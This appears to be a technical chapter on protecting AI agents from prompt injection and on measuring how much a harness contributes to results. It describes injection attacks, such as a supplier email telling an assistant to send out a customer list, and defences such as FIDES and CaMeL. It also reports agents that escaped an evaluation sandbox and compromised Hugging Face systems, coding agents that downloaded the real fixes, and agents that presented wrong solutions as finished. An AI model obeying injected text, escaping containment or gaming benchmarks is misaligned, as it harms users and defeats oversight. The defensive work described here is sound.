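The checks described so far deal with an agent's own mistakes, but a stranger can also mislead an agent into doing harm. Any email, web page or file the agent reads may contain instructions that its user did not give. If the agent follows them, this is called prompt injection. Each new source the agent reads gives strangers another way to reach it, and the damage they can do grows with the range of actions it can take.

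### The risky combination

Suppose the web shop's owner has an assistant that reads mail, opens private files and sends messages. The owner asks it to summarise this week's mail from suppliers and send the summary to the accountant. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The model receives the owner's request and the email as one sequence of tokens, and it can't reliably tell whose instructions have authority. If it follows the instruction in the email, it uses only permissions the owner granted.

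*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three properties that together make this kind of theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out.

| What the assistant can do | Private data | Untrusted text | Way out | Worst result of a misleading text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read mail, open files, send messages | yes | yes | yes | The customer list leaves the shop |
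| Read mail, send messages | yes, the mailbox | yes | yes | Private mail leaves the shop |
| Read mail, open files | yes | yes | no | A false summary |
| Open files, send messages | yes | no, if the shop wrote them all | yes | None from outside text |
| Read public web pages, send messages | no | yes | yes | Unwanted messages in the shop's name |

An assistant that can read a mailbox isn't safe even without access to files, because the mailbox holds private data and accepts text from anyone. It is also easy to overlook ways for data to leave. Willison points out that a tool that only loads an image from a web address can pass information to whoever runs the server at that address.

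Researchers at Meta turned the idea into an "Agents Rule of Two", in which the third property also covers actions that change something, such as issuing a refund. As AgentWiki summarises it, an agent may have at most two of the three properties in one session unless a person supervises it. The rule is easy to apply, but it still allows an agent without access to private data to read untrusted text and take such actions. For example, an agent that reads a shop's public complaints page and can issue refunds would satisfy the rule, but a false complaint could lose the shop money.

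### Permissions, isolation, approval and logs

The simplest measure is to grant only the permissions a task needs. To send the summary, the assistant has to read mail from suppliers and write to one address, so the harness can block access to the customer files and mail to any other address. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes two systems that work this way. AirGapAgent limits the private data that enters a conversation, and IsolateGPT keeps applications in separate contexts and controls what passes between them.

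However, limiting an agent's access in advance requires predicting what the task will need. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on 60 tasks in which the agent discovers some necessary steps only along the way, such as entering a code sent by mail to complete a checkout. One defence, Tool Filter, selects the tools at the start from the wording of the request. GPT-4o solved 53.3% of the tasks without Tool Filter and 8.3% with it, because the filter often removed tools that the agent needed later.

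Isolating an agent from networks limits where it can send data. A coding agent in an isolated sandbox, a closed environment for running programs, can't send files to an arbitrary server, but it also can't download a library or read current documentation. Designers therefore usually allow a few destinations, and data can leak through any of them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where a misled agent can put sensitive data in a plausible message that the sandbox won't block.

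When rules can't determine whether to allow an action, a person can decide. Reviewing requests takes time, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that frequent requests can lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people approve without reading. The owner could require approval only for messages to new recipients and refunds above a set amount. The harness should build each approval request from the actual call, including the recipient and attachments, because a misled model may describe the action wrongly.

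Logs let the owner find out which customers to warn and which permission to withdraw after something goes wrong, but they don't prevent it. The agent must not be able to edit them. Logs also create a second copy of private data, which the shop has to protect and eventually delete.

### Tracking where data came from

The harness can also make a permission depend on the origin of the data. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built an agent called FIDES that attaches two labels to every value. An integrity label records whether the value comes from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label can list who may read it. A value that combines several others is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. Suppose the owner and the accountant may read the suppliers' mail, but only the owner may read the salary file. For a summary that draws on both,

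{owner, accountant} ∩ {owner} = {owner}

so the harness refuses to send it to the accountant.

Applying these labels strictly would severely limit the assistant, because a single email in the model's input makes everything the model then writes untrusted, and the harness has to block any action with consequences. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and gives the model only the variables' names. If the model needs a fact from a variable, a second model without tools extracts it in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A yes or no can't contain an instruction, but it can still be wrong.

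FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with misleading instructions planted in the tools' results. Some attacks succeeded without the rules that act on the labels, so hiding the text was not enough to stop them all. With the rules on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used the reasoning model o1. With the rules off, the extra machinery lowered task success by 6.3%.

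*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a less strict approach that lets agents process untrusted data freely and blocks only particular dangerous uses of it. The designer then has to know which uses are dangerous.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates planning from reading more completely. It builds on a pattern with two models that Willison proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. For the owner's request, the steps would be:

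1. A privileged model receives the request and the tool descriptions, but none of the mail. It writes the whole plan as a short program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the mail in a variable that the privileged model never reads.
3. A quarantined model reads the mail and returns a summary. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a rule that allows or refuses the call.

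The program might be:

```
mails = search_mail(group="suppliers", days=7)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise the price changes.", mails)
send_mail(to="accountant", body=summary)
```

The misleading sentence reaches only the quarantined model. It can make the summary false, but it can't add a line that opens the customer list, because the program was complete before any model read the mail. This property, called control-flow integrity, doesn't protect the values in the program. If the owner had asked the assistant to reply to an address given in a mail, a false address could end up in the call to `send_mail`. The rule in step 4 has to catch this, for example by refusing any recipient that comes from an untrusted source.

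On AgentDojo, CaMeL stops nearly all attacks, but papers report very different figures for how many tasks it solves. According to *LACUNA* (2026), CaMeL with o4-mini solved between 62.5% and 81.4% of the tasks in each of the four domains, and one attack in 949 succeeded. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but solved only 29 of 97 tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, keeps the usual agent loop. It solved 59 tasks, but a small share of attacks succeeded. The figure of 29 is probably low, because researchers may not adapt a competing system as well as possible.

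Li and colleagues measured the same models with and without protection on their 60 tasks, using 560 combinations of a task and an attack. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Protection | Method | Tasks solved, no attack | Tasks solved under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text for the model | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
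| ProtectAI | A second model filters out suspicious text | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the task | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan, then checks departures from it | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the program before reading anything | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last column means little without the others, because an agent that does nothing also resists every attack. The filter failed because it couldn't tell attacks from the helpful third-party instructions in these tasks, such as a page's instruction that the buyer log in first. Progent had trouble assigning the right permissions among more than 30 tools, and its errors built up until it blocked almost everything useful.

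CaMeL scored zero because all 60 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. By Li and colleagues' count, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do. A fixed program can handle the owner's weekly summary but not a request to "deal with whatever the suppliers ask for", because the actions depend on what the mail says. The agents also had instructions never to ask the user for confirmation, so the experiment doesn't measure how well these designs work when a person approves exceptions.

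### Rules that explain a refusal

*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) avoids the fixed program by checking each action when the agent proposes it. The harness stores prompts, tool inputs and tool results as database tables and treats each call as a new row that must satisfy certain rules. In one task, the agent has to reorder a shirt, and an email it opens for a login code also advertises another product. A call to buy that product is well formed and looks harmless, but the rule requires the product number to come from the order history. The harness therefore refuses the call and tells the agent where to find the right number.

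With Qwen3-235B, this agent solved 61% of the AgentDyn tasks and no attack succeeded. All three ways of responding to a violation stopped nearly all attacks, but their effects on task success differed greatly. Compared with no protection, ending the run at the first violation lowered task success by 36.2 points, a message that only mentioned a security violation lowered it by 10.5 points, and the specific message raised it by 6.5 points.

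These results depend on rules fitted to each task, which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and the researchers checked by hand. A rule that the product must be the T-shirt from the order history nearly states the right answer, so part of the gain may come from the hint. Someone would have to write such rules for real work, and they can be too strict, as they were for one of the five models on AgentDojo. When one document contained both the facts the agent needed and the misleading instruction, the rules couldn't separate the two by where the data came from. Summers and colleagues then had a language model look for instructions in the text, which reintroduces the uncertainty that fixed rules avoid.

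### Several agents, and agents that use screens

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group of them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, so that a coordinator could delegate work to the others. In the shop, one agent might read the mail and another send messages. The coordinator puts a summary of the mail into its request to the sending agent. That agent's planner treats the entire request as coming from its user, so it trusts text that the first agent treated as untrusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove, under a mild assumption, that any such group with a tool that returns untrusted text has this weakness.

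Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The difference between the last two rates is too small to be strong evidence, so the main support for separate channels comes from the proof and from an attack the researchers built to show the weakness. Multi-CaMeL also lowered task success, though only modestly for the strongest models.

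Agents that use screens are harder to protect because a planner that never sees the screen has to anticipate everything that might appear on it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with a branch for each likely situation, while a quarantined model examined the screen and reported which situation applied. They report that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. Without this protection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 automatically scored tasks from OSWorld, the desktop benchmark. The protected agent solved 62 of these (57%) within five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt.

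They also report a 19% improvement for a small open model, UI-TARS, but this compares the best of three protected attempts with what appears to be one unprotected attempt. On first attempts, the protected agent solved 51 of 339 tasks and the unprotected one solved 60. Because CaMeL plans only once, it used only 1.9 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES, which calls the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

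The fixed program still prevents new actions, but a deceptive page can lead the agent into the wrong branch, for example by presenting an advertisement as a cookie notice. Rules about data can't easily prevent this, because the effect of a click depends on what is under it. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model, but their test attacks got past both defenses.

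### Enforcing and testing the limits

An instruction such as "never send customer data" is also part of the model's input, and the model may not follow it. Repeating the user's request after each tool result, a simple defence of this type, lowered the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDyn only from 37.8% to 31.2%. Training helps more, but Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, still followed 9.0% of them. Willison calls even a 95% detection rate a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one of 50 would succeed 92% of the time.

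A check in the harness returns the same result however persuasive the text is. For this reason, Shaket (2026) argues in *Agent harness engineering* that permissions, sandboxes and policies belong in the infrastructure, even as models take over other work that harnesses used to do. The infrastructure can fail too. In July 2026, agents that a frontier AI laboratory was evaluating escaped an environment meant to contain them and compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

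A designer should therefore test each limit from inside the agent's environment instead of relying on the configuration file. In the shop, a tester could put an invented customer in the private files, try to send that record to an address the shop controls, and confirm that the harness blocks and logs the attempt. The tester should repeat this whenever someone adds a tool or changes a setting, and should also run ordinary tasks to see how much the limit interferes with them.

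Passing a benchmark is weaker evidence, because a low attack success rate may not hold for attacks worded differently. Li and colleagues used a standard wording for their attacks and suspect that many newer models have trained on it.

### Identifying agents and assigning responsibility

The limits a shop sets on its own agent don't help a supplier who receives an order from that agent. The supplier can't tell whom the agent acts for, or who will pay if the order was a mistake. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes shared systems and protocols outside the agents to attribute actions to particular agents and users, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. Agent identification could build on existing login systems such as OpenID, so that the supplier could check that a known business is behind the order. The paper predicts that this infrastructure will become as indispensable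 as HTTPS, the protocol that secures web connections.

The comparison also suggests that identification has a limit, since HTTPS confirms which site a browser has reached, but the site may still be fraudulent. In the example with the customer list, the agent's identity would lead investigators to the shop's owner, who was deceived. It might not lead them to the person who sent the mail, who doesn't need an agent. Identification helps someone harmed by an agent find a responsible party, but courts or contracts still have to divide the blame among the user, the developer and the attacker.

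Privacy is another objection. If every agent carries its user's identity, shops can record who compared their prices. Temporary identities would reduce the privacy problem but make harmful agents harder to trace. People who intend harm also won't register, so services would have to turn away unregistered agents for the system to work. That would give whoever issues identities power over small developers and users of open models. A system limited to payments and contracts would avoid much of these problems, because those already require a known party.

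### Can people follow what the agent does?

Approval and logs are useful only if people understand what they are reading. A clear environment often helps both the agent and the people overseeing it. A call to `shop_refund`, for example, is easier for the owner to check than a series of clicks. Foerster and colleagues point out that when a plan is written in advance, a person can inspect it before anything happens.

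Such plans can be too long to read, however. On AgentDojo they averaged 52 lines of code with about four branches, but for tasks on a screen they averaged 213 lines with about 40. Few shop owners would check that before approving it. Nikolaou and colleagues have a program do the checking. A person states a rule, such as

Always(refund ⇒ approved)

and the program examines every path through the plan before it runs. If some path leads to a refund without approval, the planner receives that path and can add the missing step. The program simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

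Interfaces made only for agents may be harder for people to follow. When an agent works through the shop's admin page, an employee can watch and recognise each step. If it calls functions that another agent wrote, the employee may see only unfamiliar names in a log. Requiring the agent to use the page isn't always better, because a log of screen coordinates is even less informative. The shop can let the agent use its own functions and have the harness translate each important action into terms the staff know, such as "4.00 refunded on order 812, second discount". To test this, the owner could add a wrong refund to a test log and ask an employee to find it without the agent's help.

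## Judging how much the environment contributed, and what to remove as models improve

Suppose the web shop's developer gives the agent a new model and a new harness in the same week, and the share of tasks it completes rises from 70% to 82%. The new score measures the model and harness together, so the developer can't tell how much each contributed, or whether either would have helped without the other. Public leaderboards that list coding agents only by model name have the same problem, so *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) recommends comparing pairs of harness and model.

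### Dividing the credit

To separate the model's contribution from the harness's, a designer has to run each model in each harness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, did this with seven models and three coding harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. One of the harnesses, OpenCode, has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, while another, mini-SWE-agent, has only a shell. The table shows the share of 445 tasks that each of two models solved in these two harnesses. The DeepSeek figures are averages of two runs.

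| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Change from switching harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 79.3% | +9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.6% | 81.8% | −1.8 |
| Change from switching model | +13.5 | +2.5 | |

The effect of the harness depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. Its size is the difference between the two harness effects, 9.2 − (−1.8) = 11.0 points. It would be zero if the harness had the same effect on both models.

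A team that moved from Qwen in OpenCode to DeepSeek in mini-SWE-agent would gain 11.7 points. Changing the model first would add 13.5 points, and then changing the harness would subtract 1.8. Changing the harness first would add 9.2 points, and then changing the model would add 2.5. Averaging the two orders is a fair way to split the total, and it attributes 8.0 points to the model and 3.7 to the harness. But neither average predicts the team's gain from changing only one of them, so experimenters should publish the scores for all four combinations of model and harness.

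These two models show the largest contrast of the four that ran on these tasks, but it is unlikely to be chance, since the published intervals imply a standard error of about 2 points for the interaction. Much of the contrast may arise because OpenCode doesn't continue a response that reaches the maximum length. 34 of Qwen's attempts ended that way, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit on 73 tasks where OpenCode had reached it, the number of successful attempts rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. That fits the explanation, although the rise alone could be chance.

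A fair comparison also needs the same tasks and budget. Liu and Han set a common limit on steps and cut off the network, because in early runs with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the real fix from GitHub. Smaller differences can matter too. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), two harnesses made agents use a different copy of Node, which runs JavaScript, than the grader did. The grader crashed on components the agents had rebuilt, and 13 attempts were lost. Liu and Han also cite a comparison by Zheng, Han and colleagues in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

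Finally, the designer has to run the same pair again with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, Liu and Han found that a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching the harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. A single run can mislead even on a large set. With DeepSeek on the 445 tasks, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a difference that would have been statistically significant if that had been the only run. Over both runs, no difference was significant.

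### How much the harness matters on coding tasks

Several comparisons of complete harnesses found little difference on average. Across the seven models, Liu and Han's three harnesses averaged within 1.5 points of each other on the hardest tasks, although the gaps for individual models ranged from 14 points in one direction to 9 in the other. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tested three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks and found little difference except for the model Inkling, which scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in the harness Pi than in the other two. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex on scientific work. Neither harness was consistently better, and the effect varied by discipline and model.

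Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks and found gaps of 0 to 8 points. Only the largest gap might be more than chance. They also reported that one harness, OpenCode, used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, Goose. This ratio is doubtful because Goose's total probably leaves out much of the repeated input. For one model, the total works out at about 750 tokens per turn, but Liu and Han measured 800 to 16,600 tokens for the system prompt and tool definitions alone, which their harnesses send at every step. In Liu and Han's own data, the most expensive harness cost between 3% and 300% more than the cheapest, depending on the model and tasks.

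The harness may also affect how an agent fails. In Vats and Golev's results, the agent accepted an incorrect solution as finished in 14 of 100 runs in the OpenHands harness, but in none of the runs in Goose or OpenCode. A run that ends with the agent admitting failure is less dangerous than one that ends with a plausible wrong answer, although both score zero on a leaderboard.

Models seem to matter more than harnesses when both vary widely. Liu and Han cite *Agents' Last Exam*, in which scores ranged over 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, and over 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. A group of twelve scores would tend to have a wider range than a group of five, but only about 1.4 times as wide if the scores in both groups were equally varied.

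Other experiments found much larger effects. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of one harness, both with a context window of only 20,480 tokens. The first sent the model the full conversation. The second shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. The second version also helped three other models without any adjustment.

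These results are compatible. Complete coding harnesses all let the model read files, change them and run tests, so a strong model can usually reach the same outcome with any of them. The gap between harnesses becomes large when one doesn't provide something the task requires, such as the rest of a response or the agent's earlier findings.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

On ARC-AGI-3, a frontier model's scores differed by a particularly large amount between harnesses. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games. They come without instructions, but people can solve all of them. Scores also depend on how many actions the player uses. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses in September 2026. The standard harness lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context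 management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations (compaction). The table gives the scores and costs from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
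| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. At equal reasoning effort, the adapter's lead ranged from 36 points at maximum effort to 81 at low effort, and it was cheaper at every level. The adapter's scores are all so close to 100% that we can't tell from them how much extra reasoning helps. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, each score comes from a single run, so the standard harness's dip at low effort may partly be chance.

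ARC Prize considers results from the standard harness comparable because every provider's model gets the same minimal interface. The interface includes all the information needed to solve a game but leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. It originally excluded custom harnesses so that the benchmark would measure the model's intelligence and not the harness builders' ingenuity. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a handwritten harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game.

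Preserving a model's reasoning is different from supplying a strategy for a game. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, distinguished the two in a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, provided testers report the settings and the cost. He concedes that using different settings for different providers creates a "potential parity issue". ARC Prize now reports both harnesses separately.

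People still compare scores from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard harness. Astra's score in that harness was 62.7%. OpenAI's claim that Sol, at 38.3%, beat Claude Opus 5, at 30.2%, has a similar problem. Sol played the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5 played semi-private ones in ARC Prize's harness. Strands Agents claims 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own harness, but this is a vendor's figure. OpenAI has also released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as thezvi notes in *AI #197*, so the scores in the table don't describe its latest release.

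### Models that have adapted to a harness

OpenAI had looked into Sol's low score in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again at each turn. With its reasoning preserved and compaction switched on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

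OpenAI trains its models with preserved reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. This suggests co-adaptation, in which training fits a model to one environment and makes it do worse in another. But the official harness also removed information that any model could have used. Separating these explanations would require testing a model trained without preserved reasoning, both with and without it. If preserved reasoning helped that model as much as it helped Sol, the loss of information would be enough to explain the result.

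Liu and Han cite more direct evidence from Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), who found that models fine-tuned on one harness's transcripts lost up to 29 points in another, while base models' scores varied far less. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* found a similar dependence on the training harness.

Commercial coding models may be less sensitive to the choice of harness. Training does not seem to have tied Claude Opus 5.5 closely to Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. On the 45 hardest tasks, the model solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code led by about 2 points, which could be chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 tasks in DeepSeek's own harness and between 19 and 23 in the other three. Coding harnesses may be similar enough for skills to transfer, or the companies may train on several of them.

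A designer can sensibly start with the provider's settings, since the model was probably trained with them. OpenAI recommends using its newer interface with preserved reasoning and compaction. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this advice, but a designer can test it with one extra set of runs.

### Do better models make environment design redundant?

The evidence that they do comes largely from shell-only agents. SWE-agent's special tools helped GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, but its developers' later mini-SWE-agent has none of them. It also doesn't shorten the record of a run, so the run ends when the record no longer fits in the context window. With Claude Opus 5.5, mini-SWE-agent performed about as well as the two elaborate products on the hardest tasks.

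Other results support this view. Liu and Han cite Fan and colleagues, who found that capable models did as well with only a shell and cost less. They also cite Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who tested 35 consecutive releases of one harness with a fixed model and found that token use nearly doubled without a significant improvement in scores. In an ARC-AGI-3 competition, ARC Prize (2026) gave a prize to an entry whose best run had all of its extra machinery switched off. Models can also learn to do without some tools. Wei and colleagues, for example, trained models to pick out small details without a zoom tool.

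The case against is that current models still show large gains, such as Astra's on ARC-AGI-3 and those in Lewis's experiment. But the two sides are mostly talking about different components.

| Component | Evidence from recent models | Can a better model do without it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Special tools for viewing, searching and editing files | Strong models do about as well with a shell | Often, if it has a shell |
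| Keeping and shortening the record | 29 more tasks out of 169 in Lewis's small window, and 36 points or more for Astra | Partly, by writing better notes |
| Strategies written for one task | 97.1% on a known game, 0% on an unfamiliar one | Yes, if it can work out its own |
| Facts that never reach the model | Logs, or pixels lost when the harness shrinks an image | No, it needs some way to get them |
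| Permissions and approvals | Their purpose is to limit harm, not raise scores | No |

A shell-only agent also has a substantial environment, because the shell gives it access to a whole computer, with a file system that can hold notes, programs that do exact calculations, and tests that report errors. Its success shows that a strong model can use general tools in place of specialized ones, but it doesn't show that the model could work without tools.

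The two sides' results really conflict only on the record, since mini-SWE-agent does well without managing it. Task length explains much of this conflict. With Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of 45 attempts in mini-SWE-agent outgrew the context window, but most were on tasks the model also failed in the other harnesses, so managing the record would have rescued few of them. Long games and very small windows leave much less room for the record. A designer can find out whether a particular agent needs its record managed by counting how often its successful runs come close to filling the window.

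In the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, the best score for an OpenAI model rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% within a few months, so a better model can make up for much of a harness's limitations. But Astra still gained 36 points at the same reasoning effort from a harness that preserved its reasoning. Future models may close that gap, as some people expect, but it may still be worth closing now.

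### What to remove after an upgrade

When a new model arrives, some parts of the harness may no longer help. They still take up tokens. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, so a 100-step run includes 1.66 million tokens of them. The equivalent for mini-SWE-agent is 80,000. The designer can find out which parts to drop by removing them one at a time:

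1. Run the new model in the unchanged harness at least twice, to measure how much results vary by chance.
2. Remove one component and run the same tasks with the same budget.
3. Compare success task by task, along with total tokens and the kinds of failure.
4. If the agent does no worse, leave the component out and use the smaller harness as the baseline for the next removal. Otherwise, put it back.
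5. Test the final harness on tasks that played no part in these decisions.

The fourth step matters because two components can do the same job. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools in one test and its shell in another. Each time, Claude Opus 5's score on the 45 hardest tasks changed by at most one task, presumably because it could edit files with the remaining tools. A designer who concluded that both were unnecessary and removed them together would leave the agent with almost no way to edit files. If the designer removes the editing tools first and then tests the smaller harness with and without the shell, the results will immediately show the loss.

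Showing that results are "no worse" also requires enough tasks. Suppose that 13% of tasks change outcome between two runs and the totals are equal. The standard error is then √(0.13/n), by the paired formula from the section on finding failures. With 45 tasks this is 5.4 points, so the designer can rule out only a loss of more than about 9 points. With 445 tasks, the limit is about 3 points. A component that prevents rare but serious errors needs its own test, because an ordinary set of tasks may never trigger it.

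A smaller harness doesn't always save money. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the hardest tasks, mini-SWE-agent sent the least text at the start of a run but used the most tokens overall, because the model took an average of 141 steps, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

The procedure doesn't apply to permissions and approvals. If the shop stopped requiring the owner's approval for large refunds, the agent would probably complete more tasks, and the change would look like an improvement. The relevant test is whether a mistaken or misled agent could then pay out money.

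The designer should also keep the removed components and a record of the results. The shop may later switch to a cheaper model, and weaker models have often gained more from structured tools. Even for the same model, the preferred interface can change from one task to another, as Shi and colleagues found when they compared MCP with a command line.

### Safety evaluations

A safety evaluation may test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a network. If the evaluators use a poor harness, a low score may reflect the harness, and the model may succeed once someone deploys it in a better one. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test dangerous skills, but its results show how large the error could be. At low effort, Astra scored 17.5% in the standard harness and 98.0% with settings its provider already offered. If evaluators had required extra safeguards at a score of 50% and had run only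 the first of these tests, they would have concluded that Astra needed none.

OpenAI reports that this wasn't the first time it had traced a surprisingly low benchmark score to a generic harness that dropped the model's reasoning. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do should therefore try several environments, including the provider's own settings and one in which the model can run code, and then give skilled people time to improve the most promising one. The highest score they confirm is a lower bound on the model's ability. If each round of improvement still raises the score, the model's true ability is probably higher.

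The best of many harnesses may have scored highest because of luck or answers built into it, as in the automatic searches described earlier, so evaluators should run it again on new tasks. Leaks can also inflate scores, as happened with the coding agents that downloaded the real fixes.

This use of the results differs from ARC Prize's. A standard harness suits ranking models, because they all work under the same rules, but not judging danger, because an attacker can use whichever harness works best.

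The deployed agent needs a separate test with its real permissions, monitors and approval steps. These safeguards may stop an action the model could otherwise carry out, but they offer no protection if someone obtains the weights and runs them in another harness. The results can also go out of date when the harness changes, even if the model stays the same. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular harnesses publish more than two releases a day. Testing every release in full would be impractical, but a developer could run a small fixed set of dangerous-capability tasks on each one and repeat the full evaluation whenever the score rises by more than the usual variation between reruns.
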